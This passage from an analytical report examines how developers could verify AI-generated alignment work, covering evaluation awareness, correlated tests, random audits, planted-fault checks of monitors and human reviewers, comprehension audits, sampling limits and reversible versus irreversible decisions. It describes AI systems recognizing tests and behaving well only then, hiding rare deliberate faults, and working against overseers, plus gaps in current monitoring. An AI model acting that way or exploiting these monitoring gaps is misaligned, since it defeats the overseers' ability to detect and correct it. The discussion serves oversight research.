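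The disagreement is hard to settle with present models, but Drexler's argument requires a diversity among models that developers may struggle to obtain. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but were worth about two independent votes. Even if developers prevented collusion, the judges could still share blind spots.

### Why passing a test may prove little

A developer might test whether a verifier reports what it sees. A trustworthy verifier would pass, but so would one that recognizes tests and behaves well only during them.

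Frontier models can often tell a test from real use, according to research summarized in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). A model may also recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning, so a transcript with no mention of testing doesn't show that the model was unaware of the test. The effect of this recognition on behaviour is less clear. It changed behaviour in some studies, though not always in the same direction, but barely changed the answers of open-weight models in another.

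*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that different measures of evaluation awareness mostly didn't agree. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant, so a developer can't rule out evaluation awareness with a reassuring score on one measure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

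Running more tests may not help much. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would behave badly in real use. Suppose also that a bad model has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests, while a good model always passes. If the results are independent, passing all five lowers the chance that the model is bad to less than 0.01%. But if a bad model recognizes either all five tests or none of them, five passes provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is still about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that treating related results as independent could make a safety assessment far too confident even when every result in it is correct.

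### Checks that people can keep

Random audits of real work partly avoid this problem. If experts choose which pieces to examine after the work is finished, the generator can't behave well only on those pieces. It could still behave well everywhere until an opportunity to misbehave is valuable enough, so audits are better at detecting common faults than a rare, deliberate one.

Planting known faults shows how many of them the whole system of checks lets through, which ordinary audits can't measure. American airports already add images of fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to test samples whose results the inspectors know but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies do the same by planting flaws, such as code with a hidden backdoor, throughout their agents' work and reporting the share that gets past both the AI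 monitors and the human reviewers.

Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted faults, but nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers who back them up. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, mostly after AI has selected it, so those reviewers can catch almost nothing that the monitors miss. The tests would probably overstate real detection, since people and models may be more careful when they suspect a test. The planted faults must also resemble the generator's real errors.

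People also need to be able to examine the evidence without relying on the AI systems they are checking. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". An expert who reads only a model's summary of an experiment can check the summary's logic but not whether the experiment happened. A developer can keep complete logs on a separate server, let auditors read them directly, and have people rerun some of the experiments with their own tools. These measures still won't reveal what an agent chose not to investigate.

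The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 test whether a team understands its work, rather than checking the work itself. An independent auditor chooses a contribution, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the team responsible for it. The team must explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. No single member has to know everything, but someone must understand each important part.

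| What the audit covers | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, how the implementation behaves, and how the team did the work | Thorough |
| Main findings and the analysis behind them | Good familiarity |
| Why the model behaves as it does internally | No more than is usual in the field |

If the team fails, it has to stop developing that contribution and delay any release that depends on it until the problem is fixed. The team can appeal. After repeated failures, its unit loses the right to release work and must roll back affected releases.

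These consequences distinguish the audits from ordinary reporting, which rarely forces anyone to stop. Bodkin and colleagues expect them to improve oversight even between audits, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But the audits remain a proposal, and they test understanding rather than correctness, so they could miss a mistake in an argument that a team understands thoroughly and wrongly accepts.

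### What 300 clean samples show

Suppose experts examine 300 randomly chosen pieces of accepted work and find no faults. If 1% of all accepted work were faulty, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the experts can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. When no faults are found, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples. If the experts had found one fault, the limit would be about 1.6%.

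The limit applies only to faults that the experts can recognize. If they notice half of the faults in the samples they check, 300 clean samples show only that the fault rate is below about 2%. If they can't recognize a certain kind of fault at all, the audit provides no evidence about it, however many samples they check. The result also applies only to the work they sampled from, so a new model or more training would require a new audit.

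A low rate can still leave many faults. Among a million accepted pieces, 1% is 10,000. Lower limits quickly become expensive:

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean samples needed | Expert time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 750 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 7,500 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person about four years full-time. If a generator hides a serious fault in one of every 10,000 pieces, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including a faulty piece.

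### Decisions that can and can't be undone

A 1% fault rate may be acceptable for changes to an internal tool. If a developer makes 1,000 changes and each bad one takes an hour to undo, undoing them all takes ten hours. In cases like this, relying on a verifier with a known average error rate makes sense, as long as somebody notices and corrects the errors.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a way to control the average. Several overseers score each action that an agent is considering, and the system penalizes actions whose scores differ from those of a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The weight of the penalty, λ, changes after every action:

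new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target),

where η sets the size of the adjustment and the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. The long-run rate of harm then settles at or below the target, even if the agent is working against its overseers. In tests, weaker overseers successfully constrained a stronger coding agent that the researchers had made misaligned.

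The method needs a safe fallback and learns only from observed harm. It therefore suits a long series of reversible decisions but can't justify a single irreversible one. Buhl and colleagues' safety case has a similar limit, because it requires the maximum damage from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, to be small compared with what is at stake.

Whether a decision is reversible in practice also depends on how fast people react. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for two and a half hours after that. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 more actions in that time. A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and people could review 50 a week,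 as they do at Anthropic, clearing the backlog would take almost two years, though a company could presumably review faster in an emergency.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the severe or hard-to-reverse decisions that only people may authorize, such as large training runs, deployments and the shutdown of agents. A person can still approve whatever an agent recommends without really judging it, so they also suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the human decision-makers reject. The evidence for such a decision also has to exist beforehand and address the worst plausible outcome, because good average results don't make up for a permanent failure.

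### When human review is the worse alternative

Some sceptics think that no evidence could justify a complete handover. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) argues that fully automating alignment research is nearly a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that takes over the research is itself alignment work, the last that people do. If people have no further say, they can't correct that system if it is misaligned. A possible exception is a system that faithfully simulates the people it replaces and so, in a sense, keeps consulting them.

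The strongest reply to doubts about AI verifiers is that people also fail, and keeping them in charge may be more dangerous. Human overseers get tired of false alarms, make mistakes, leak secrets and sometimes sabotage their employers. They are also slow. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and this delay puts pressure on reviewers to approve work quickly. Judging AI verifiers against an ideal reviewer with unlimited time would therefore be unfair.

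This reply can be strong when people can check only a small share of the work. Suppose they have time to read 100 of the 1,000 pieces and catch 90% of the faults in what they read. They would find about nine of the 100 faulty pieces. The AI verifier with shared blind spots checks all 1,000 and finds 58, so a developer who rejected it and relied on people instead would miss about 91 faults rather than 42.

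If the verifier checks everything first and people then read 100 of the pieces it accepted, they would find only about four more faults. But from those four the developer would learn that more than 4% of accepted work is faulty, when she expected about 1%. Without that sample, she would not know that the verifier catches 58 faults instead of 90. The reply therefore supports adding AI verifiers but does little to justify removing people.

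The reply is also weaker for irreversible decisions. A company makes few of them, so its experts could spend weeks on each, and lack of time is not a good reason to delegate. The experts may still lack the skill to judge the evidence, but then they would also struggle to establish that an AI verifier can judge it better. Instead of delegating, a developer can produce less work, or delay a decision, until people are able to check it.
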